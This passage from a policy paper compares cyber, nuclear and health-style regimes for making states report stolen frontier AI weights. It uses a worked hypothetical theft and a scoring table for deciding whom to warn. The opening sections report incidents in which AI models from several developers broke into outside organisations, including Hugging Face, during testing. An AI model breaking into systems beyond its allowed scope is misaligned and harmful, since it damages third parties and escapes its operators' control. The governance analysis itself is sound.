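Most of the developers disclosed their incidents after outsiders already knew something about them. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI (2026) explained it. The news site The Information reported Meta's incident from unnamed sources before the company's statement, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Anthropic is the main exception. When it published, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

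Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It started on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, told the organisations three days later and went public three days after that. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went undetected for months before Anthropic found them and disclosed them in less than a week. This case is a strong argument for developers to warn each other early about stolen weights, since a second victim may only start looking after hearing about the first.

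According to OpenAI (2026), the British institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but didn't warn OpenAI, a US company, until 3 August. The warning took six days even though the two organisations already worked together. That was probably fine for an incident already under control, but it would be slow for stolen weights.

These companies would probably be less open about a weight theft than about an escape, because a theft may leave no traces outside the developer's own systems. An escape may also impress some customers by showing how capable the model is, while a theft shows only that the company failed to protect its most valuable asset.

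### What reached the EU's AI Office

OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch note, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it. The office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October.

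On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) adds that these could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. More than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission had not said publicly whether any EU organisations were affected.

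The reports name the two companies that disclosed first, but not Meta or Google, whose models misbehaved in the same tests as Anthropic's. This may be justified, since the Hugging Face break-in was more serious. But Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Meta also faced some scrutiny. Apparently two days after its disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) issued a letter questioning whether its safeguards were adequate. A lawyer advising the next company could reasonably conclude that it's safer to say little. Requiring every developer to report would weaken that argument, because reporting would no longer single a company out.

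### What could make reporting easier for companies

Staged reporting, as under NIS2, largely resolves the objection that early reporting is unreliable and distracting. Hugging Face published useful information without knowing which model had attacked it, and OpenAI published a useful first account, then added to it twice in the next eight days.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. The US Congress tried in CIRCIA, the federal reporting law whose final rule is still pending. Courts can't admit these reports as evidence, and regulators can't base enforcement on information obtained solely through them. But as with the liability clause in NIS2, the protection covers only the report, so plaintiffs can still use other documents to prove negligence.

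Danish aviation offers some evidence that such protection works. In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory for air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, kept the reports confidential and largely exempted those who reported from punishment. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But an air traffic controller has much less at stake than a company that has lost its weights, and because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, the figures don't show how much each contributed. A rule for weights could also combine a duty to report with protection for those who do.

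A confidential report to government also spares the company a public scandal, at least for a while. But a company listed in the United States may have to tell investors. A 2023 SEC rule gave companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it was material, meaning important to investors. The US attorney general could delay disclosure by up to 30 days if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Without a delay, the thief could learn from the company's filing that it had discovered the breach, before most foreign governments knew about it.

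### The national security exclusions in NIS2

Once a government knows of a theft, it has its own reasons for silence, and NIS2 leaves room for them. Article 2, as published by EUR-Lex, contains three exclusions that matter here:

- The directive doesn't cover public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement.
- A state may exempt specific companies from the reporting duty for their work in those fields, or for services they provide only to such bodies.
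- No duty in the directive requires anyone to supply information if disclosing it would harm a state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence.

A defence ministry would have no duty under NIS2 to report the theft of a model copy it ran on its own servers. A developer with a military contract would still have a duty to report unless the state had exempted it, and the exemption would apply only to its military work, so its consumer chatbot would still be covered. This is awkward if the chatbot and the military version use the same weights, because a thief who copies the military version also has the model behind the chatbot.

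The third exclusion is the broadest. A government could accept a developer's report but not tell other states, on the grounds that doing so would harm its own security. The EU's Court of Justice has held that states must justify exceptions of this kind, not simply invoke them. But a state that doesn't know a warning was withheld can't challenge the decision.

### What a warning gives away

A warning about a weight theft can reveal how the home state learned of it. If investigators traced the theft through a server they secretly monitor, a thief who saw the warning's list of indicators could work out which server to abandon. The FBI had secret access to the Hive ransomware group's network for about six months before announcing the operation, and an earlier announcement would have ended that access. An intelligence service may learn of a weight theft before the developer does and hesitate to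 tell it for the same reason.

Warning a close ally can also be risky. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had entered the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014, watched it attack the US State Department and alerted the Americans. American sources later told journalists that a Western ally had helped, which angered Dutch officials. The warning helped the Americans defend themselves, but the Dutch bore most of the risk.

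A warning about stolen AI weights also mostly benefits other countries, while the home state gives up secrets, suffers embarrassment and perhaps damages one of its most valuable companies. Governments have concealed nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks for similar reasons. The home state's main selfish reason to share is that it may later need a warning from another country.

### Choosing whom to tell

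The choice can be written as a comparison. The home state should notify another state when

**expected help + reciprocity > exposure + what the thief learns**

The benefits of reporting a breach to another country are the help the recipient can give, such as seizing a server, and the value of being warned in return later. The risks are harm to the developer and to the home state's intelligence sources, and the advantage the thief gains if it learns of the report.

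The table applies this to three recipients and two kinds of notice. A short notice includes only that the theft happened, what the model can do, and the address of any server in the recipient's territory. A full notice adds the other indicators, how the home state detected the theft, and whom it suspects. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

| Recipient | Notice | Help | Reciprocity | Exposure | What the thief learns | Balance |
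|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Full | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | +9 |
| Ally | Short | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +7 |
| Neutral state | Full | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Neutral state | Short | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| Suspected thief, if guilty | Full | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | −14 |
| Suspected thief, if guilty | Short | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −4 |

With these scores, the ally gets the full notice and the neutral state gets the short one. Cutting the content makes it worthwhile to warn the neutral state, which is the main reply to officials who think a warning must reveal everything or not be sent.

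### When the suspected thief is among the recipients

The home state will rarely be certain who took the weights. Suppose the thief moved the files through a server in a rival country. The rival's intelligence service may be responsible, or a criminal gang may have rented the server. A short notice is worth +2 if the rival is innocent, since it then resembles the neutral state, and −4 if it is guilty. If the probability of guilt is *p*, the expected balance is 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 2 − 6*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below one third, so on these numbers even fairly weak suspicion justifies silence.

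That changes once the thief knows that the victim has noticed, for instance because the developer has cut the connection or the press has reported the theft. The thief then learns almost nothing new from the notice. If the column for what the thief learns is set to zero, notifying is the better choice in the same calculation unless the home state is more than 80% sure of the rival's guilt. Much of the case for secrecy therefore disappears soon after a theft becomes public.

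The scores also leave out some reasons to contact a likely culprit. Only the rival's police can seize a server on its territory. A direct message may keep the rival from misreading sudden defensive measures as preparations for an attack. The home state could warn its allies first, secure whatever evidence it can reach, and then send the rival the server's address without explaining how it found the server.

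When a channel sends the same notice to every member and the suspected thief is a member, the home state has to either write a notice it's willing to let the suspect read or avoid the channel. Any rule that requires states to notify all the others will have this problem.

Each added recipient raises the risk of a leak, even when no recipient is a suspect. If each of 26 governments had an independent 2% chance of leaking the notice, the chance of at least one leak would be about 41%, compared with about 8% for four governments. The real odds are unknown, but recipients' networks aren't always secure. The Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36 reported in 2022 that Russian hackers had thoroughly compromised the Hungarian foreign ministry's systems, so the Russian government might have read a confidential notice sent there.

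To limit how widely the details spread, a few governments could receive the full notice at once, under a restrictive Traffic Light Protocol label, and the others a short notice later. The short notice might never go out, however, if officials keep finding reasons to wait. Under the SEC's rule, the attorney general's delay lapses unless the attorney general extends it. A rule on weight breaches could likewise let a government withhold the wider notice for a fixed period, after which it would go out unless a senior official renewed the delay.

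## How nuclear and health notification work

States already have binding duties to report nuclear accidents and dangerous disease outbreaks. The current rules followed official silence by the Soviet Union over Chernobyl in 1986 and by China over the respiratory disease SARS in 2002 and 2003. Unlike stolen weights, radiation and disease tend to be noticed abroad whether or not a government reports them.

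### What the Early Notification Convention requires

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The accident must also involve a listed activity. The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, the transport of fuel and waste, and the use of radioactive materials in medicine, industry and spacecraft. Nuclear weapons are not listed, but states may report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would report accidents involving weapons.

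A state therefore has to warn others while harm is only possible. But the Convention doesn't define "significance" or set a radiation threshold, so the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether its neighbours need to know.

Notification has two stages. The state must "forthwith" tell the states that the accident has physically affected or may affect, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send whatever it knows of the following:

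- the facility involved, the cause and how the accident may develop;
- the amount, composition and height of the release;
- current and forecast weather;
- radiation measurements;
- protective measures outside the site, taken or planned;
- how the release will probably change over time.

These details let a neighbouring state work out where the radioactive cloud will go and whom to protect. The notifying state only has to send the data it has at the time, but must add to them at appropriate intervals as the emergency develops.

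Neither "forthwith" nor "promptly" sets a deadline in hours. Unlike under NIS2's 24-hour deadline, a state that knows of an accident can't wait until hour 23 and claim to be on time, but nobody can identify the hour when a slow state broke the rule. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice unless the other state opted out of this when it joined.

The IAEA must immediately forward the first notice to all parties to the Convention, its own member states, any other state that may be affected and relevant international organisations. The state where the accident happened can choose which governments to contact directly, but once it has told the IAEA, it can't restrict the news to them. Other governments can then ask the agency for the detailed data, which they may use freely unless the sender provided them in confidence. The agency and every party must also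 have a contact point available around the clock.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government didn't warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. Staff suspected their own plant until measurements elsewhere and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

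Polish monitoring stations detected the radiation themselves, and on 29 April Poland began giving children stable iodine, which keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland. More than 10 million children eventually received it. Iodine works best shortly before exposure or within hours of it, so earlier notice from Moscow would have made the measure more effective. States adopted the Convention five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later.

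The next accident on that scale was at Fukushima in Japan. Japan notified the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day an earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power. Television crews were already filming the disaster, so Japan could not realistically have kept it secret, but useful details were hard to get. In its 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA described early communication with its Japanese contact point as difficult. Communication improved after the agency's head visited Japan and liaison officers moved to Tokyo. Japan first rated the accident at level 4 on the seven-level international scale and did not raise it to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, until a month later.

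In April 2011, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant released thousands of tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. Later that year, IAEA members expanded the agency's role in emergencies. As well as forwarding messages, it now analyses the available information and sets out how the accident might develop. This helps small countries without nuclear experts, which can learn little from raw measurements. Countries without AI experts would have the same trouble interpreting a stolen model's test scores.

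### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. No government had reported an accident. The IAEA's emergency centre asked the European networks for their measurements, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. The lowest concentration detected, 0.8 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air, was less than a hundred-thousandth of the highest, 145 millibecquerels.

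Scientists worked backwards from these readings to the source. Romania's data were especially helpful because its several dozen stations took readings several times a day, while most European sites took them weekly. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports that the Romanian data showed a short-lived plume crossing the country between 29 September and 3 October. The ruthenium had arrived without the other materials that a damaged reactor would release, which suggested that it came from a plant that reprocesses spent fuel.

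Masson and colleagues' *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019) compiled 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of material deposited on the ground. The data pointed to a reprocessing facility in the southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex in Russia, and ruled out both a crashed satellite and a source in Romania. Four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak had high concentrations in the last week of September.

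Russia repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved in the 2017 ruthenium release. No country had accepted responsibility when *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* was published, which calls the release probably the largest accidental one from civilian reprocessing. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that an international commission had reached no joint conclusion. A Russian institute had still not answered technical questions from four of the commission's European members.

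The responsible state may not have broken the Convention. The levels that reached the rest of Europe were too low to threaten health, so it could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad. By detecting the release, other countries learned that something had happened, roughly where, and at what kind of plant, but they couldn't make a government admit it or explain the cause.

### Stolen nuclear material

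An accident treaty is an imperfect model for theft, but nuclear law also has a rule specifically for stolen material. If nuclear material is stolen, or there is a credible threat of theft, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) requires a state to take appropriate steps to notify other states "which appear to it to be concerned" and to do so "as soon as possible". Where appropriate, it must also tell the IAEA. This is probably the closest binding precedent for a duty to report stolen weights, because the duty applies even if the theft has harmed nobody. However, the state that lost the material decides which states are concerned. It doesn't have to share anything that national law forbids it to share or that would jeopardise its security, and the convention excludes military material. The convention also aims to recover what was stolen,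 which doesn't work for weights.

The IAEA also runs a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escaped official control. States report to it voluntarily (Power Technology, *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*). By the end of 2025 it held 4,626 incidents going back to 1993, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. The motive was unclear in about a quarter of all the incidents. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts.

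Governments will report embarrassing losses without a legal duty to do so, as the participation of 145 countries shows. But most of the entries are minor, such as a missing industrial gauge or a contaminated load of scrap metal. Only 14% involve nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and the last seizure of weapons-usable material in kilogram quantities was in 1994. IAEA (2025) lists 147 incidents for 2024, three of which probably involved trafficking or malicious use. A single entry among so many attracts little attention. There are so few frontier AI developers that even an anonymous report of stolen weights might identify the victim, so states would probably be more reluctant to file one.

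### How a country reports an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 197 states. Until 2005 they required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not cover SARS, which began spreading in southern China in November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) received an official report only the following February. The revised Regulations cover any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its cause, including a laboratory accident or a deliberate release.

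A report moves through the system in five steps:

1. A clinic, hospital or laboratory notices more illness or death than it would expect and reports it to the health authorities.
2. National officials assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours.
3. If the event may be an international emergency, the country notifies WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Each country has a national focal point for this, which WHO can reach at any time.
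4. The country keeps sending details, such as laboratory results, the number of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken.
5. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting the country and a committee of experts.

WHO may hear of an urgent event up to 72 hours after national officials do. The International Health Regulations set separate time limits for assessing an event and for notifying WHO, which makes it harder to argue that a long investigation hasn't yet produced anything to report. That argument is easier to make under NIS2. The Regulations call for local doctors and officials to pass the news upwards immediately, but set no fixed time limit for doing so.

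Officials assess an event with a flow chart in Annex 2, which asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require a notification. If an official worries that other countries will close their borders, the answer to the last question is "yes", so this worry, the usual motive for keeping quiet, counts in favour of reporting.

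Countries must immediately report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, according to a WHO brief for governments. They don't first have to answer the questions used to assess other events. Gomez and colleagues adapted this list for the theft of AI weights. With such a list, a local official doesn't have to predict what will happen next, because experts have already decided that one case is dangerous enough to report.

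For a second group of diseases, including cholera, yellow fever, pneumonic plague and Ebola, officials must always go through the four questions but don't always have to notify WHO. If a country has too little information to answer the questions, it should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

WHO generally withholds a country's report from other states until, for example, it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders. It can also share the report earlier if the country can't contain the outbreak. Withholding reports makes early reporting less risky for the affected country, but it may leave others uninformed during the days when they could prepare. The IAEA has no discretion to withhold a nuclear notice.

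### When WHO hears from someone else

The biggest change after SARS was that WHO no longer has to wait for a government to report an event. It may use reports from doctors, newspapers, online mailing lists or other countries. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the country concerned to verify it, and the country has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply what it knows. WHO normally has to tell governments where a report came from, and may keep a source confidential only when it can justify doing so.

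WHO must then offer to help assess the risk. If the country refuses and the danger is serious enough, WHO should share the information it has with other states. It can't send inspectors without permission or fine anyone, but it has some leverage over a government that refuses to answer, because it may discuss the outbreak without that government.

Other countries also have a reporting duty. If a traveller arrives in Germany with a dangerous infection caught elsewhere, Germany must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours of getting the evidence. The country where the outbreak started therefore can't keep it secret simply by not reporting it. A similar rule for AI would require a state to report finding another country's stolen model on a server in its territory, even if the home state hadn't reported the theft.

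### The amendments of 2025

The latest changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert and require each country to name an authority that coordinates its work under the Regulations. Several of the changes strengthen notification. Countries "should" now consult WHO about unclear events, where previously the word was "may". WHO likewise "should", rather than "may", share information about a serious outbreak when a country refuses its help. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which sets out the changes to the text, also shows that new wording in Annex 2 requires officials to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, such as the one that began the outbreak in Wuhan.

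Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every party that doesn't reject them within ten months. Eleven rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw the rejection once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have rejected them for political reasons, mainly a fear that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. The rejecting states remain bound by the earlier text.

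The United States and the EU had wanted a stronger way to check whether countries comply. The Regulations instead set up a committee of all the parties and describe its role as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". States that won't accept penalties for hiding a disease are unlikely to accept them soon for hiding a theft from one of their most valuable companies.

### Ebola and COVID-19

The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013. Guinea did not notify WHO until the following March, mostly because nobody had recognised the disease before then, and its health system had few means of doing so. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014, four and a half months after the notification. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking reported in 2015 that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in making the declaration. A notification deadline would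 not have shortened either delay, because the first was a failure to detect the disease and the second came after WHO had been notified.

WHO first learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from public sources. On 31 December 2019 it picked up a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website and a message on ProMED, a mailing list for disease reports. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, a day later than the Regulations allow. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

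The official review panel, headed by the former leaders Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, when WHO's emergency committee first met. It found the alert system too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and criticised the confidentiality and verification rules for holding WHO back. It also criticised the countries that received the warning, many of which waited through February to see what would happen although they already knew enough to act.

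### The price of reporting

A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports within days. During the Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO hadn't recommended, according to the Stocking panel. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and reported it quickly. Dozens of countries then restricted travel from southern Africa, some before they had looked for Omicron at home. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting new variants.

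The Regulations let countries take extra measures within limits. A country whose measures significantly disrupt travel or trade has to give WHO its reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't overrule it. The Stocking panel wanted rewards for countries that report promptly and penalties for those that impose unjustified bans, but the 2025 amendments include no such penalties.

A state that reported stolen AI weights could face a similar reaction. Foreign developers might move their models out of its data centres, and a government that controls exports of AI chips might question whether to trust the country with them. Some of this would be sensible, since a country that can't protect weights shouldn't hold more of them. But if only the countries that reported thefts faced this reaction, others would mainly learn not to report.

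### Who would notice stolen weights

Hiding a nuclear accident or an outbreak is risky because outsiders may expose it. Wind can carry radiation across borders, and neighbouring countries can measure it without anyone's permission. Under the Early Notification Convention, a party that has no nuclear activities and borders a country with a nuclear programme that hasn't joined can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system. Infected people also cross borders, and a doctor or laboratory in another country can identify the disease from a patient.

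Copying an AI model's weights gives off nothing that a neighbouring country can measure. A nuclear operator can discover a theft by measuring its material and finding less than it should have, but an AI developer can't detect copying this way because the original weights stay in place. The people who might notice a theft of weights are in a weaker position than a radiation monitoring station or a hospital.

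| Possible observer | What they might see | Why other states might not hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence services | The thief's messages or servers | A warning could expose the source |
| Hosting and network companies | A very large transfer, or unexplained computing | Encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data |
| Investigators of a later cyberattack | Signs that the attacker used a powerful model | The attacker might have been an ordinary customer of the developer |
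| Researchers and journalists | Weights or access for sale online | A state that stole a model has no reason to sell it |
| The developer's staff | The company's own evidence of the theft | They may fear losing their jobs or being sued |

Staff at an AI developer are the nearest equivalent to the doctors who first see a new disease, because some of them would know for certain that a breach had happened. Like those doctors, they need protection when they report it. The Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about the new illness on 30 December 2019, and the police reprimanded him a few days later. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities or inside the company. It doesn't protect reports to foreign governments, so a warning to other countries would still depend on American officials passing it on.

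To detect theft, governments could also require a sealed meter on the connections out of the machines that hold a model's weights, with readings that the developer can't alter. A terabyte of weights would be a lot of data for a machine that normally sends out text, equal to some 220 million 750-word answers at about 4.5 kilobytes each. The meter would have to sit close to the weights, because a service with hundreds of millions of users could send that much ordinary traffic within days, which would hide the theft. It wouldn't catch an employee who used a portable drive or a thief who sent the file slowly. Its readings would go to the home state, so other countries would learn nothing from them unless they also had access.

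If Canadian officials heard a rumour that someone had stolen weights from a French developer, they could ask France about it. But no international body could require France to answer within 24 hours, or tell other states if it refused, as WHO can for disease outbreaks. WHO's power to ask may be the easiest part of the nuclear or health regime to copy, because it costs little and needs no inspectors. France could still deny the theft, but a false denial would be riskier than saying nothing because it would be on record if the weights later turned up for sale.

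## One hypothetical weight theft under cyber, nuclear and health rules

A single invented case shows how the three kinds of rules differ. Its facts stay the same until the two variations further on:

- A US developer sells a frontier model in Europe and lets customers host their own versions, so it counts as a cloud provider. The parent company owns the weights and provides the service itself. Its EU main establishment is in Ireland.
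- One Saturday, an intruder with an employee's stolen password copies all the weights, unencrypted, from the developer's machines in a Finnish data centre to rented servers in a third country outside the EU.
- At 09:00 on Monday an engineer notices the transfer. By 09:00 on Tuesday the developer is reasonably certain that the files were the weights.
- Earlier tests showed that the model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.
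- Nobody knows who the thief is, and nobody has yet come to harm.

### Under the cyber rules as they stand

The theft meets the trade-secret criterion for cloud companies, so NIS2 should make it reportable. But Ireland has no NIS2 law yet, so the developer has no duty under the directive to report it there. It could still call Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Matheson's *Cyberattacks are an imminent threat during Ireland's EU presidency* reports that several Irish regulators will share the supervision of NIS2. The NCSC will lead them, and it published guidance for company boards in July, according to American Legal Blogger's *Irish NCSC Issues Cyber Governance Guidance for Management Boards* (2026).

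Finland has a NIS2 law, but Ireland has jurisdiction over this developer. The Finnish company that runs the data centre can say that its systems worked, since the intruder logged in with a valid password. The American government may therefore be the first to hear of the theft, because the White House expects developers to disclose incidents immediately. Whether Ireland and Finland then hear about it depends on what American agencies choose to tell them.

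If Ireland's law were in force instead, the reporting period would start at 09:00 on Tuesday. The early warning would be due by 09:00 on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 09:00 on Friday. If the developer had signed the AI Act's code of practice, it would also have until Sunday to tell the AI Office.

Irish officials would then have to inform "affected" member states, with no fixed deadline. Finland should qualify on any sensible reading, because the intruder was in machines there, but the other 25 states might not. No EU rule would require Ireland to tell the third country, even though the files are on its territory.

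Finland would learn that someone had attacked the developer, how serious the incident seemed and which addresses the intruder used. It might not learn that the stolen model is good at hacking. Irish officials could demand an update from the developer, but Finnish officials would have less power over the developer. Article 26(5) of NIS2 (European Union, 2022) lets a state take enforcement measures over systems on its territory only after another state asks for its help, and only within the limits of that request, so Finland would have to wait for Ireland to ask.

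Today, notice of the theft would not pass from the company to Ireland. If an Irish law required the company to report the theft, the notice might still not reach the rest of the EU or countries outside it.

### Under a rule modelled on the nuclear convention

Suppose states had adopted a treaty like the Early Notification Convention, covering any loss of weights that could cause serious harm in another country. The duty to notify would apply before anyone was hurt, and it would clearly cover the theft of a model that is good at hacking.

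It is less clear which state would have to send the notice. The nuclear convention covers the facilities and activities of a state and of people and companies under its jurisdiction or control. A reactor normally has one responsible government, but this theft involves a US company, an Irish establishment and a Finnish building, so each government could wait for the others. The treaty would have to name one of them, perhaps the state where the weights were stored, and require the other two to pass on what they know.

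The duty to notify "forthwith" also has little effect until a government knows about the theft. The nuclear convention binds states and relies on their national laws to make operators report. American nuclear plants, for example, have between one and 24 hours to tell their regulator about an incident, depending on its severity (Ortega, 2025, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). Without a similar law for AI developers, the company could stay silent and no state would have broken the treaty.

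If the developer had to report within 24 hours, as under NIS2, the responsible government would know by 09:00 on Wednesday. It could notify an international agency that morning, and the agency could inform every party, including the third country, the same day. But no such agency exists for AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* notes that no international body has the task of coordinating responses to AI incidents.

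The notifying state would first report what happened, when and where. It would then describe the model's abilities, the hardware it needs and how complete the copy is, instead of giving weather and radiation readings. An affected state could ask for more, and the notifying state would have to answer promptly, as far as reasonably practicable. But if the developer said nothing, no neighbour could detect the theft the way Swedish staff detected Chernobyl.

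### Under a rule modelled on the health regulations

A rule modelled on the International Health Regulations would place the first duty to report on Finland, because countries report events on their own territory. But Finnish officials may not know about the theft, because the developer deals with Ireland on cybersecurity. If the developer told Ireland, Ireland would have to inform the international body within 24 hours, even if Finland had not, because countries must also report dangers they find elsewhere.

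If the model were on a list of those whose theft is always notifiable, officials would only have to confirm the theft. Otherwise they would apply the regulations' four questions. They could disagree about whether the impact is serious when nobody has been harmed yet, but the event is unusual and the files are already in another country. Those two "yes" answers are enough to require notification.

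If the company had the same 24-hour deadline, officials would hear of the theft by Wednesday. They would then have 48 hours to assess it and another 24 to notify the international body, so that body might not hear until 09:00 on Saturday, a week after the copying. For a listed model, the assessment should take minutes, so the notice could arrive by Thursday.

Under the health model, the international body could share the report with other states almost at once, since the theft has already crossed a border. It could also demand answers from Finland or the third country, and act on a tip from an employee or a journalist. The body could therefore learn of the theft even if a government doesn't report it, provided that somebody outside the government knows enough to give the tip.

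### If the developer leaks the weights by accident

Suppose that there was no intruder. An engineer put the weights on an open server, and strangers downloaded them and posted them online.

The trade-secret criterion in NIS2 would still apply, because it doesn't require malice. The duty to notify would also be clear under a nuclear-style treaty, and under health-style rules the international body could learn of the leak from social media and ask for verification. Outsiders can see a public leak for themselves, much as they can measure radiation.

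Secrecy would no longer help anyone. Other governments would mainly need the developer to confirm that the files are real and say what the model can do. A Finnish authority could also tell the public about the leak under Article 23(7) of NIS2, after consulting the developer.

Under all three sets of rules, a company that deliberately publishes a model as capable as the stolen one would report nothing, because it has suffered no breach. The danger to other countries may nevertheless be the same.

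### If investigators suspect a foreign state

If the evidence instead pointed to the third country's intelligence service, Ireland could use the national security exclusion in NIS2 to withhold the notice, while American agencies could warn their closest allies privately. Governments with strong cyber teams would probably learn a great deal, but the rest of the EU might learn nothing.

The nuclear rules would suit this theft least. Once the responsible state notified the agency, every party would receive the first notice, including the suspect. The state could leave out its suspicions and evidence, since the first notice needs only basic facts, but the suspect would still learn that the victim had noticed the theft. Governments would probably insist on a security exception before joining, and a broad exception could let them avoid the duty to notify.

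Health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, so Finland wouldn't have to accuse anyone. The international body could ask the third country whether the files were on a server there. But because the files had crossed a border, the body might share the report with all members sooner than the investigators wanted.

### The results side by side

The table returns to the original case and assumes that companies have 24 hours to report under all three models.

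| | Cyber rules, with an Irish law in force | Nuclear-style treaty | Health-style rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger before harm | Yes, for the theft of trade secrets | Yes, if serious harm abroad is possible | Yes, for a listed model or after two "yes" answers |
| Speed | Ireland by Wednesday; no deadline for telling other states | All parties possibly by Wednesday evening | International body by Saturday, or Thursday for a listed model |
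| Legal force | Binding inside the EU; voluntary elsewhere | Binding on states; companies need national laws | Binding on states; companies need national laws |
| Membership | 27 EU states | States that join; the nuclear original has more than 120 parties | States that join; the health original binds 197 |
| Secrecy | Home state largely chooses the recipients | Every party receives the first notice | International body can sometimes hold the report back |
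| Outside checking | Other response teams can ask questions | Very little, because weights leave nothing to measure | International body can use tips and demand an answer |
| Usefulness to recipients | Good on the break-in, poor on the model | Good on the model, if the treaty lists the right data | Good once experts have assessed the danger |

The nuclear model is the fastest because it leaves the least room for deliberation, which is also why it works badly when a member is hostile. The health model is slower but can still work when a government fails to report. Only the cyber rules already have people on duty to receive a notification.

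### Published proposals that borrow from several fields

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has set out one of the most detailed mixed regimes, drawing on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It works in four steps:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat.
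2. Any event that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident.
3. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates any emergency response.
4. The agency can then investigate the cause, with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

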